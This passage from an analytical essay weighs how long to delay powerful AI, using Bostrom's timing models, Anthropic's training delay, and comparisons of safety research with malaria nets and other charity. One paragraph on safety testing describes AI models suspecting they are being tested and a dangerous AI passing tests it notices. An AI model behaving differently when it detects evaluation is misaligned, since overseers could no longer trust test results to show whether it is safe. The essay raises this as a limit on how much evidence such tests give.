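| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

The percentages are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% to 45%. Long waits make sense mainly when the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. Very fast research soon removes most of the risk, while very slow research reduces it too little to justify waiting unless the risk is extreme.

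Discounting usually lengthens the wait, because it gives less weight to the centuries of life that a successful launch would add. But it can shorten the wait if life after AI would be much better than life now, because impatient people want the better life soon.

### The price of a year

The same model gives an exchange rate between speed and safety. If the current launch risk is P, another year's delay raises life expectancy only if it cuts the risk by more than about

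m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

With a 10% launch risk, waiting a year loses 2.25 percentage points of the prize, because 2.5% of people die during the year and 90% of them would have survived the launch. Everyone else gets an extra year of ordinary life, worth 1/1,400 of the prize, or 0.07 points. The net loss is 0.025 × 0.9 − 0.0007 = 0.0218, or about 2.2 points. Discounting at 3% lowers it to 1.9 points.

For a short delay, 2.2 points is probably too high. Deaths at 170,000 a day come to 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of eight billion people, not 2.5%. Bostrom uses a constant death rate that gives the right average of 40 years, but most people alive today will die decades from now. With the actual death rate, a year's delay pays if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 points. (Over a delay of decades, today's population would grow old, and the yearly cost would rise.)

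Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If two years cut it from 10% to 5%, the wait would be good for people alive today at either death rate. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants much more time, and argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Roughly 8% of people alive today would die during a ten-year delay. For the delay to benefit people alive today, a 10% risk would have to fall to about 3%, but a 50% risk would only have to fall to about 47%.

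#### Binder's rule

On the impersonal view, a much smaller cut in AI risk justifies a year's delay. Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites, weighs the risk of launching AI against the other dangers that could end humanity while we wait. In this model, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly risk of extinction from those other dangers. This is why, in the earlier example, a year's delay had to cut a 10% AI risk by only about 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile.

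If AI risk shrinks at a steady rate r and other dangers carry a yearly extinction risk m, the rule is to launch once AI risk falls to m/(m + r). If m is 0.1% and r is 10%, that means waiting until AI risk is about 1%. Someone who counts only the lives of existing people can use almost the same rule, but m becomes an individual's yearly risk of death. With Bostrom's figure of 2.5% for m and the same r, they would launch when AI risk is about 20%.

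This gap can make safety research backfire. Suppose a new technique cuts the risk from 25% to 15%. A developer who cares only about living people, or only about their own life, may now launch, although waiting would still be better for humanity in the long term. Without the technique, the developer would have waited longer.

#### When AI brings money instead of years

The economist Charles Jones modelled a similar choice in a 2024 paper. According to Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

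Suppose that incomes grow by 10% a year while the AI runs, the risk of extinction is 1% a year, and people now value a year of life at six years' income. Each extra year of running the AI permanently raises incomes by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. The planner should therefore switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten years' income (10% ÷ 1%). If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, that happens after 40 years, when the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, it happens after four and a half years, when the total risk is about 4%.

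If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept much more risk. It makes little sense to risk your life for a second car, but it may make sense for a treatment that would otherwise come too late. The person-affecting case for speed therefore depends much more on AI's medical benefits than on economic growth.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until powerful AI is ready to deploy, then pause before deploying it widely. He would pause at that stage because researchers can learn far more from the actual system than from its weaker predecessors, and can also use it to help with safety work.

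He assumes very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months after the system exists, and fast progress for about another year. Progress then returns to its earlier pace for several years and finally becomes very slow. Under these assumptions, the best pause is often a few months or a few years. In many of his scenarios, it would also be better to speed up the first stage, before the system exists. In one, powerful AI would be ready in five years by default, and the best time to launch it is 1.3 years from now.

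Another version of the model adds safety tests. The system's initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk. Ignoring any safety work done in the meantime, a single pass lowers the estimated risk to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%. Because the tests are so informative, it is better to base the launch decision on their results than to fix a date in advance. But the system in Bostrom's model can't recognise a test, whereas the later Claude models often suspected they were being tested. If a dangerous AI passes whenever it notices a test, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety.

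The advice also works only if someone pauses at the end, so anyone who speeds up the first stage is relying on other people to do that. Bostrom notes that a developer can pause on its own only until a competitor catches up, and that the leading companies are now only a few months apart. A government moratorium could last longer, but he worries that it might push the work into military or secret programmes, or become permanent. Unused computing power could also build up during the moratorium and make progress explosive once it ends.

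### Who gains and who decides

People of different ages would choose different launch dates for powerful AI. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year, so a year's delay barely lowers their chance of living until the launch. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should accept the delay only if it cuts a 10% risk of dying from the launch by about 9 percentage points.

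Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. But if 70 years is a full life and further years add little, it would favour a later launch, because launching early would mainly endanger the young. He doubts that people near death think further years add little. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

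#### Children and later generations

Older people may want to delay powerful AI for their grandchildren's sake. Bostrom answers that younger people also love their parents and grandparents, and so have a similar reason to want it sooner, which means the two wishes roughly cancel out. That may be true for relatives who are already alive. But people also want their families, and humanity, to continue after them, and the unborn have no opposing wish to hurry for the sake of older relatives.

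Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait before launch. With a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the timing model gives a launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. Someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations could wait nearly 20 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%.

The models also leave out moral objections that many people would have to a risky launch. Bostrom says in a footnote that the launch risk can stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill, so the now-or-never calculation treats a 33% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a third of humanity. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live longer. If anything, the gamble is worse, because it could leave nobody to carry on.

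#### Consent

A few companies or governments could launch powerful AI on behalf of everyone, whereas a heart patient chooses surgery for themselves. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent first, and criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. He also doubts that ordinary people share the preferences assumed in the models. Most people would probably think it mad to be asked what risk of everyone dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000.

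Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the omission of the impersonal view a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions other people draw from the paper. Readers may well quote the 97% without its conditions, but that doesn't make the calculation wrong. The objection about consent is more serious, because even if an early launch would raise average life expectancy, that wouldn't by itself entitle a company to impose the risk on people who would refuse it.

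### How far anyone can move the date

All these models assume that somebody can choose the launch date, but in practice a huge amount of money is already bringing it closer. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). The data-centre revenue alone comes to nearly $50 million an hour. If progress simply followed this spending, a donor who added $1 million would bring AI forward by just over a minute. About 140 people die in that time, so the gift would still have some value, but the real effect would be smaller because Nvidia's revenue is only part of what the world spends on AI.

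Slowing down is hard too, even for a leading company. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls the delay substantial, though he still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland estimates the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues, but thinks this is a slight underestimate.

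A three-day delay would lead to at most about 510,000 deaths among people alive today, which is terrible but less than 0.01% of humanity. The delay is worth it for them if it cuts the risk of everyone dying by at least 0.004 to 0.02 percentage points, depending on which death rate we use. Six more weeks of preparation could plausibly reduce the risk by that much.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei has proposed that governments require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay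 superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland gets similar figures, but they come from the same group's modelling and so don't independently confirm the estimates.

Competition from China limits how much an American slowdown could achieve, though perhaps less than people think. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy. For the same reason, speeding up American AI also speeds up its Chinese rivals. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly complains that Anthropic's race to superintelligence encourages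 other companies to race.

### What the next researcher should do

Someone can believe that AI should arrive soon and still do more good by making it safer. The best launch date depends on the total risk and the total number of deaths, but a career choice depends on how much one person can change either.

In the earlier examples, one more engineer brought powerful AI forward by about two hours, at the price of two hours' less preparation, and a safety researcher cut the risk of catastrophe by five in a million. With a 10% launch risk and eight billion people, those guesses imply:

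| Effect of one career | Expected lives of people alive today |
|---|---|
| Engineer brings AI's cures forward | About 14,000 saved |
| Engineer leaves less time for preparation | About 24,000 lost |
| Safety researcher reduces the risk | About 40,000 saved |
| Safety researcher, if AI would do 80% of the work in time | About 8,000 saved |

The engineer does more harm than good here because the example assumes that losing a month of preparation adds 0.1 points to the risk, or 1.2 points for a year. At today's death rate, a year's delay is as bad as adding 0.6 points of risk, though Bostrom's figure is 2.2 points. If losing a month of preparation added only 0.05 points, the engineer's two effects would nearly cancel out. If it added almost nothing, the engineer would do more good than the safety researcher in the last row. On the impersonal view, only the changes in risk really matter.

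The biologist's project, which saved 600,000 years of life, is also competitive if we count only living people. If each person the safety researcher saves gets 40 more years, saving 40,000 people adds 1.6 million years, but saving 8,000 adds only 320,000, about half the biologist's total. If each person gets 1,400 more years, saving even 8,000 people adds more than 11 million. That comparison is a little unfair to the biologist, because some of the biologist's patients would also live long enough to benefit from AI. Without extreme life extension, the person-affecting view therefore gives no clear reason to leave medicine for safety research.

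Slower AI also makes the biologist's work more valuable, because the treatment has longer to help patients before AI can replace it. If a slowdown guaranteed two more years with neither an AI cure nor a catastrophe, the expected gain from moving the biologist's cure from year 20 to year 18 would rise from 0.30 to 0.37 years. Anthropic's delay of a few days would hardly change that gain.

A treatment that slowed ageing would also make people less likely to die while waiting for safer AI. Bostrom imagines us becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years, even without powerful AI. People could then wait 50 years for safety research at a lower risk of death than they now face in ten years.

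## Choosing between projects when AI's arrival date is uncertain

A treatment that slowed ageing would help patients whenever powerful AI arrived, and would also make it easier to wait for safety research. Other projects benefit both medicine and AI safety more directly. Someone who doesn't know whether to plan for powerful AI in 2030 or 2040 should consider those projects before choosing between medicine and AI risk.

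### Protective technology first

In 2002 Bostrom recommended differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose AI lets small groups design deadly viruses from year 8, good defences arrive in year 10, and the chance of a disaster in between is 1% a year. The total risk is about 2%. Speeding up all of biology by a year brings both dates forward, so the gap remains two years and the risk stays the same. Speeding up only the defences by a year cuts the gap to one year and the risk to about 1%.

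Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives priority to defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and now leads this work at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. A hospital can install air filters without predicting when powerful AI will arrive, because the filters start working at once and catch ordinary flu viruses as well as engineered ones. A biologist could help test such defences without retraining in machine learning.

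AI tools for biology are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that gives vetted developers and government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's life-sciences model. OpenAI calls this "defensive acceleration". *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is using the model to develop vaccines faster, including for a strain of Ebola that has no licensed vaccine. Another partner plans to use it to screen mutant enzymes, partly to learn more about biological threats. That knowledge is useful to attackers as well as defenders, so the programme counts as differential development only if the vetting keeps attackers out.

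The case is clearer in software. Computers can check proofs about programs as they do in mathematics, and AI has become much better at writing proofs. Attackers and defenders can both use a bug that an AI finds, but a proof that a program lacks a certain kind of bug gives attackers almost nothing. The proof also still holds when a much more capable AI attacks the program.

These proofs don't make a system completely secure. A proof may rule out one kind of bug but not others, or hold only for inputs up to a certain size. An attacker can also get in by tricking an employee. And an AI that gets better at writing proofs may also get better at AI research, which would accelerate capabilities. The deferral objection applies as well, since the AI of 2028 will presumably write the same proofs more cheaply, but those proofs would come too late for a hospital that hackers attack in 2027.

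### Does general progress make AI safer?

Some good projects in health or development may also reduce AI risk, though not necessarily all. Richer societies can spend more on safety, as Aschenbrenner argued, and healthier people can do more of everything, including research.

The timing weakens this argument. A two-year-old saved by a mosquito net in 2027 will be five in 2030 and 15 in 2040, too young to do safety research in either year. Adults who recover from an illness could contribute sooner, but very few of them work on AI or have much say in how governments regulate it.

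Greater prosperity also increases spending on dangerous AI work. If world income, AI spending and AI safety spending all rise by 1%, the balance between AI and safety spending stays the same. If safety spending instead rises by 1.5%, it grows by half a percentage point more than AI spending. On the earlier guess that doubling a field of 2,000 people would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, this extra growth would cut it by about 0.005 points. Hiring ten more researchers at $250,000 each would have the same effect for $2.5 million a year, while 1% of world income is more than $1 trillion.

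Zaremba's history of electricity supports the same conclusion. After Edison's power station lit up part of Manhattan in 1882, electricity started fires and killed workers and bystanders. It became safe because people insulated wires, set up testing laboratories and wrote electrical codes. Growth helped pay for this work, but people still had to do it. A health project should get extra credit for making AI go better if there is a specific way it would do so, as with a laboratory that would detect an engineered outbreak early. Otherwise the extra credit should be close to zero.

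### Malaria nets against risk research

For most projects, then, donors do have to choose. Malaria nets make a good comparison because GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities, has estimated what they achieve. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) describes a $276 million grant for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects only about 46 million of these to be extra nets, since another funder would have paid for some anyway. It expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per life saved. Its longer record gives a similar figure of roughly $4,300, based on an estimate that more than $1 billion for malaria prevention will save more than 235,000 lives (GiveWell, 2026).

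At $4,100 per life, $10 million saves about 2,400 people. If we count only people alive today, and the catastrophe would kill all eight billion of them, risk research does equally well when it cuts the probability by

2,400 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000003, or three in ten million.

The threshold changes a little if we count years of life. Nets mostly save small children. If each child gains 60 years, and the average person would lose 40 to extinction, research has to cut the risk by 4.5 in ten million. If AI goes well and everyone lives for centuries, the children gain those centuries too, and the threshold falls back to about three in ten million.

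Three in ten million sounds easy to beat. Suppose $10 million pays eight researchers for five years, and that each of them cuts the risk by five in a million, as in the earlier examples. Here is what happens when those guesses change:

| Assumption about the $10 million | Cut in risk, in ten-millionths | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 400 | 320,000 |
| AI would do 80% of the work in time | 80 | 64,000 |
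| Each researcher achieves 100 times less | 4 | 3,200 |
| Both of these | 0.8 | 640 |
| Nets instead | none | 2,400 |

The research estimates differ by a factor of 500, and no experiment could narrow the range. Even if we could rerun history, we would need about 16 trillion reruns with the grant and as many without it to reliably detect a difference in risk of three in ten million, assuming the risk without the grant was 10%.

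GiveWell is unsure about nets too, but much less so. Its best guess is that the grant is 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and the middle half of its estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. If deaths prevented vary in proportion, that range means $10 million saves between 800 and 3,200 people. GiveWell can also check its predictions, and it says survey data from 2023–24 show that earlier campaigns in the country reduced malaria and child deaths by roughly as much as it had expected.

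#### Sceptical and cautious donors

Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible on average doesn't need to be confident in the first row of the table. If that row has a 1% chance of being right, and the research otherwise achieves nothing, the research still saves an expected 3,200 lives.

A sceptic can answer that the 1% is also a guess. If you compare 100 projects using unreliable estimates and pick the best-looking one, you will probably pick one that somebody overestimated. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse, and it affects rough estimates much more than good ones. The sceptic should therefore reduce the estimate for the research more than the estimate for nets. In the first row, the research estimate would have to be cut by a factor of more than 130 for nets to be the better choice. In the third row, cutting it by a third would be enough.

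What a cautious donor should do depends on what they are cautious about. If they hate the idea of achieving nothing, they should buy nets, because even the first row implies a 99.996% chance that the research grant won't prevent a catastrophe. If they mainly want the world to avoid its worst outcomes, they should lean towards risk research. A donor who worries about doing harm has a further reason to prefer nets, since some safety work speeds up AI. (Nets aren't entirely free of this worry. GiveWell says a grant this big could lead other funders to cut their own contributions.)

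Donors who want an outside estimate may not find one. In August 2026 EA Funds launched a Transformative AI Fund, which pays for work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Giving What We Can lists the fund in *Effective Altruism Funds* but hasn't evaluated it, so it doesn't yet recommend it.

### When the benefits arrive

GiveWell found that only 47% of mosquito nets in the Congo were still in good condition after 18 months, though people often assume that a net protects a child for about three years. A net hung in January 2027 will therefore do most of its good by the end of 2028, before the dates most forecasts give for powerful AI. In a forum discussion, *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation wrote, speaking personally, that AI's arrival date makes no difference to the daily work of distributing nets, and for nets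 this seems right.

Deworming pills are cheap, and much of the case for them is that treated children earn more as adults, a benefit that takes decades to arrive. GiveWell accounts for such delays with a discount rate, which was 4% a year in 2022. Of that, 1.4 percentage points covered the chance that some major change would make the forecast of benefits useless.

*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a forum post from that year, argued that 1.4 points was too low. If transformative AI (TAI) has a 50% chance of arriving within 18 years, and the yearly chance x is constant, then (1 − x)^18 = 0.5 and x is 3.8%. The post also allowed for other upheavals and raised the total discount rate to 7%, which cut the estimated value of deworming charities by 45–46%.

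Today's forecasts put AI's arrival sooner, which makes the effect much bigger. A 50% chance of AI within four years implies a yearly chance of about 16%, and adding that to the original 4% discount rate gives 20%. An income gain spread evenly over years 10 to 50 would then keep only about 6% of the value it has at 4%.

That probably goes too far, because it treats the extra income as worthless from the day AI arrives. One reader of the post pointed out that AI might take years to affect the poorest countries. In another discussion, *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people working on global health*, a commenter similarly said that the benefits of earlier technological revolutions reached the poor late. Someone else replied that the Industrial Revolution had still probably done more for poor countries than any health programme. Both can be true. The value of deworming depends on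 when the children who took the pills become rich enough not to need the extra income. If AI takes away their jobs instead, they will need that income more.

Nets lose much less value even if AI eliminates all long-term income gains. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* puts these gains at 20–30% of the benefits of its top charities. Without them, the grant in the Congo would fall from 16 times the benchmark to between 11 and 13, still well above the 6 that GiveWell requires. And if AI lengthens lives, saving a child in 2027 is worth more than GiveWell assumes.

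### When a mix of projects makes sense

Diminishing returns are the best reason for a large funder to spread its money. Jack Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, suggests thinking of each opportunity as having a price. Lewars advises large donors, so he has a stake in how they see their options, but the idea is useful. Nets in the Congo offer 16 times GiveWell's benchmark, the next project might offer 12 times, and the price gets worse as more money arrives.

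Suppose the first $10 million for risk research saves 20,000 expected lives and each further $10 million saves half as many as the one before, while every $10 million spent on nets saves 2,400. A funder with $60 million should give $40 million to research and $20 million to nets, because the fourth $10 million for research still saves 2,500 lives but the fifth would save only 1,250. A donor with only $10 million should give it all to research, or all to nets if others have already provided the first $40 million for research. Splitting a small gift rarely does the most good, because it is too small to change how many lives the next dollar saves in either area.

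Uncertainty about when AI will arrive matters less than it seems, because we can average over the possible dates, as the formula for expected years gained does, and choose the project with the best average. It matters more when we can learn something and then change course. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (Häberli, 2025) urged people in every field to plan for AI, without saying that everyone should work on AI safety. A first-year university student replied that there was a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, and asked whether that was a reason to drop everything and rush into AI safety.

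If rushing helps only when AI comes early, and staying put helps only when it comes late, then at a 25% chance of early arrival, rushing is the better choice only if it does more than three times as much good in its favourable case as staying put does in its own. The student preferred to stay, but proposed switching as fast as possible if even conservative forecasters came to expect such AI before 2040. This is a hedge because the student specified what evidence would change the plan. It works only if the student can finish switching before such AI arrives.

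Moral disagreement can also justify a mix. If we weight each project's value under each moral view by the probability that the view is right, the impersonal view dominates the total, because so many future lives depend on survival. Some funders avoid this by giving each view its own budget, which is called worldview diversification. This limits the damage if one theory is wrong, but nobody has a good formula for setting the budgets.

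Personal fit matters more for careers than for donations. In the last section's example, a typical safety researcher added 1.6 million years of life for people alive today, and the biologist's treatment added 600,000. By those figures, a biologist who would be less than 38% as good as the typical safety researcher would add more years by staying in biology.

People can also use these reasons as excuses. A cancer researcher might justify continuing as a hedge against AI arriving late, but the balance that matters is across everyone's work, and the world already has that hedge because medicine gets far more money than AI risk does. It helps to ask whether you would make the same choice if AI were certain to arrive in 2029 as you would if it were certain not to arrive before 2050. If so, the forecast isn't affecting your decision. That is fine if you hand out mosquito nets, which help people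 soon, but suspicious if you are developing a drug that will take 20 years.

### What two large funders have done

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives away money mostly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) says it raised that allocation from $175 million mainly because it expects far more charitable money in future, which will use up the cheapest ways of saving lives. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* says the AI boom itself seems likely to produce a surge of giving.

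AI's effect on the world is a secondary reason to spend sooner. If AI goes safely and makes everyone much richer, donations to global health will do less good later, so a fixed global health budget should be spent sooner. Undercutting here leads a funder to buy *more* nets, because it lowers the value of waiting more than it lowers the value of nets. Coefficient Giving is also rapidly expanding its AI work. It will now pay up to $100 to save a year of healthy life, twice its previous limit, and warns that the future money it is counting on may never appear. Two of its leaders disagree about when AI will arrive, and only one sees worldview diversification as an additional reason for the decision.

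#### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation funds both medicine and work on AI risk. Its chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that it would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on "AI resilience", without saying how much each would get. The money comes from a stake in OpenAI then worth about $130 billion. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026) promised at least $1 billion within a year. He bases the spending on the foundation's mission of making sure that very capable AI benefits everyone, since AI could speed up cures and will also create dangers that society has to prepare for. Neither announcement estimates how much good a dollar does in each area.

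Zaremba adds that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He now thinks alignment is only part of the problem, and also wants independent testers and better defences outside the AI companies.

The main announcements so far are:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Alzheimer's research | Over $100 million |
| Public data for medical research | Over $125 million |
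| AI resilience | Over $130 million |
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million |
| Getting hepatitis C treatment to patients | $100 million |
| Community nonprofits | $50 million |
| AI for city services, in partnership | $50 million |

The jobs figure comes from The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*, the nonprofit figure from the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), and the city figure from the Rockefeller Foundation, the OpenAI Foundation's partner.

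Of the money given so far from the $25 billion commitment, about 63% has gone to diseases and 37% to resilience. This is only 1.4% of the commitment, so the ratio could easily change. Resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, as well as the safety of AI models. Model safety is a small enough field that one funder can make a big difference. If a quarter of the resilience money went to it, that would be about $33 million, nearly as much as the UK's whole Alignment Project.

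The foundation is a poor guide to what a neutral donor would choose, though. It gets richer as OpenAI succeeds and has an obvious interest in showing that AI cures diseases. It is also new to giving on this scale. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), it gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024.

Most of its medical grants are based on the assumption that AI will supply the intelligence but not everything else that medicine needs. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, expect many of the remaining breakthroughs in medicine to need new observations as well as better AI. One grant pays for measurements of how drugs spread through the body, because many drug candidates fail when researchers cannot predict this. Another funds an attempt to obtain and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, which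 companies usually keep secret. A third pays researchers to measure which targets appear on the surface of tumour cells, so that AI can design better personal cancer vaccines.

The hepatitis C grant funds a programme that will use AI to help get existing pills to patients, so it doesn't depend on a new discovery. pharmaphorum's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $100m to boost hepatitis C cure rates* says the pills cure more than 95% of patients in as little as eight to 12 weeks. OpenAI Foundation's *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* lists doubling cure rates as the programme's first goal. If the programme works, patients will benefit within a few years, whatever happens to AI.

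Alzheimer's research is a longer bet, and Trefethen calls it a clear test of whether AI can change what is possible in human health. That is a good reason for a foundation linked to OpenAI to fund it, but it doesn't show that this is the best use of $100 million. The same money would buy enough bed nets to save about 24,000 children, or 1.4 million years of life. If an Alzheimer's cure would save 20 million years of healthy life a year, the grants would have to bring it forward by about four weeks to do as much good. But if the cure was 20 years away, and AI reduces the value of these grants as much as it did the biologist's project, they would have to bring it forward by six months. Datasets that an AI would otherwise have to wait for might do that, but one more drug candidate probably wouldn't.
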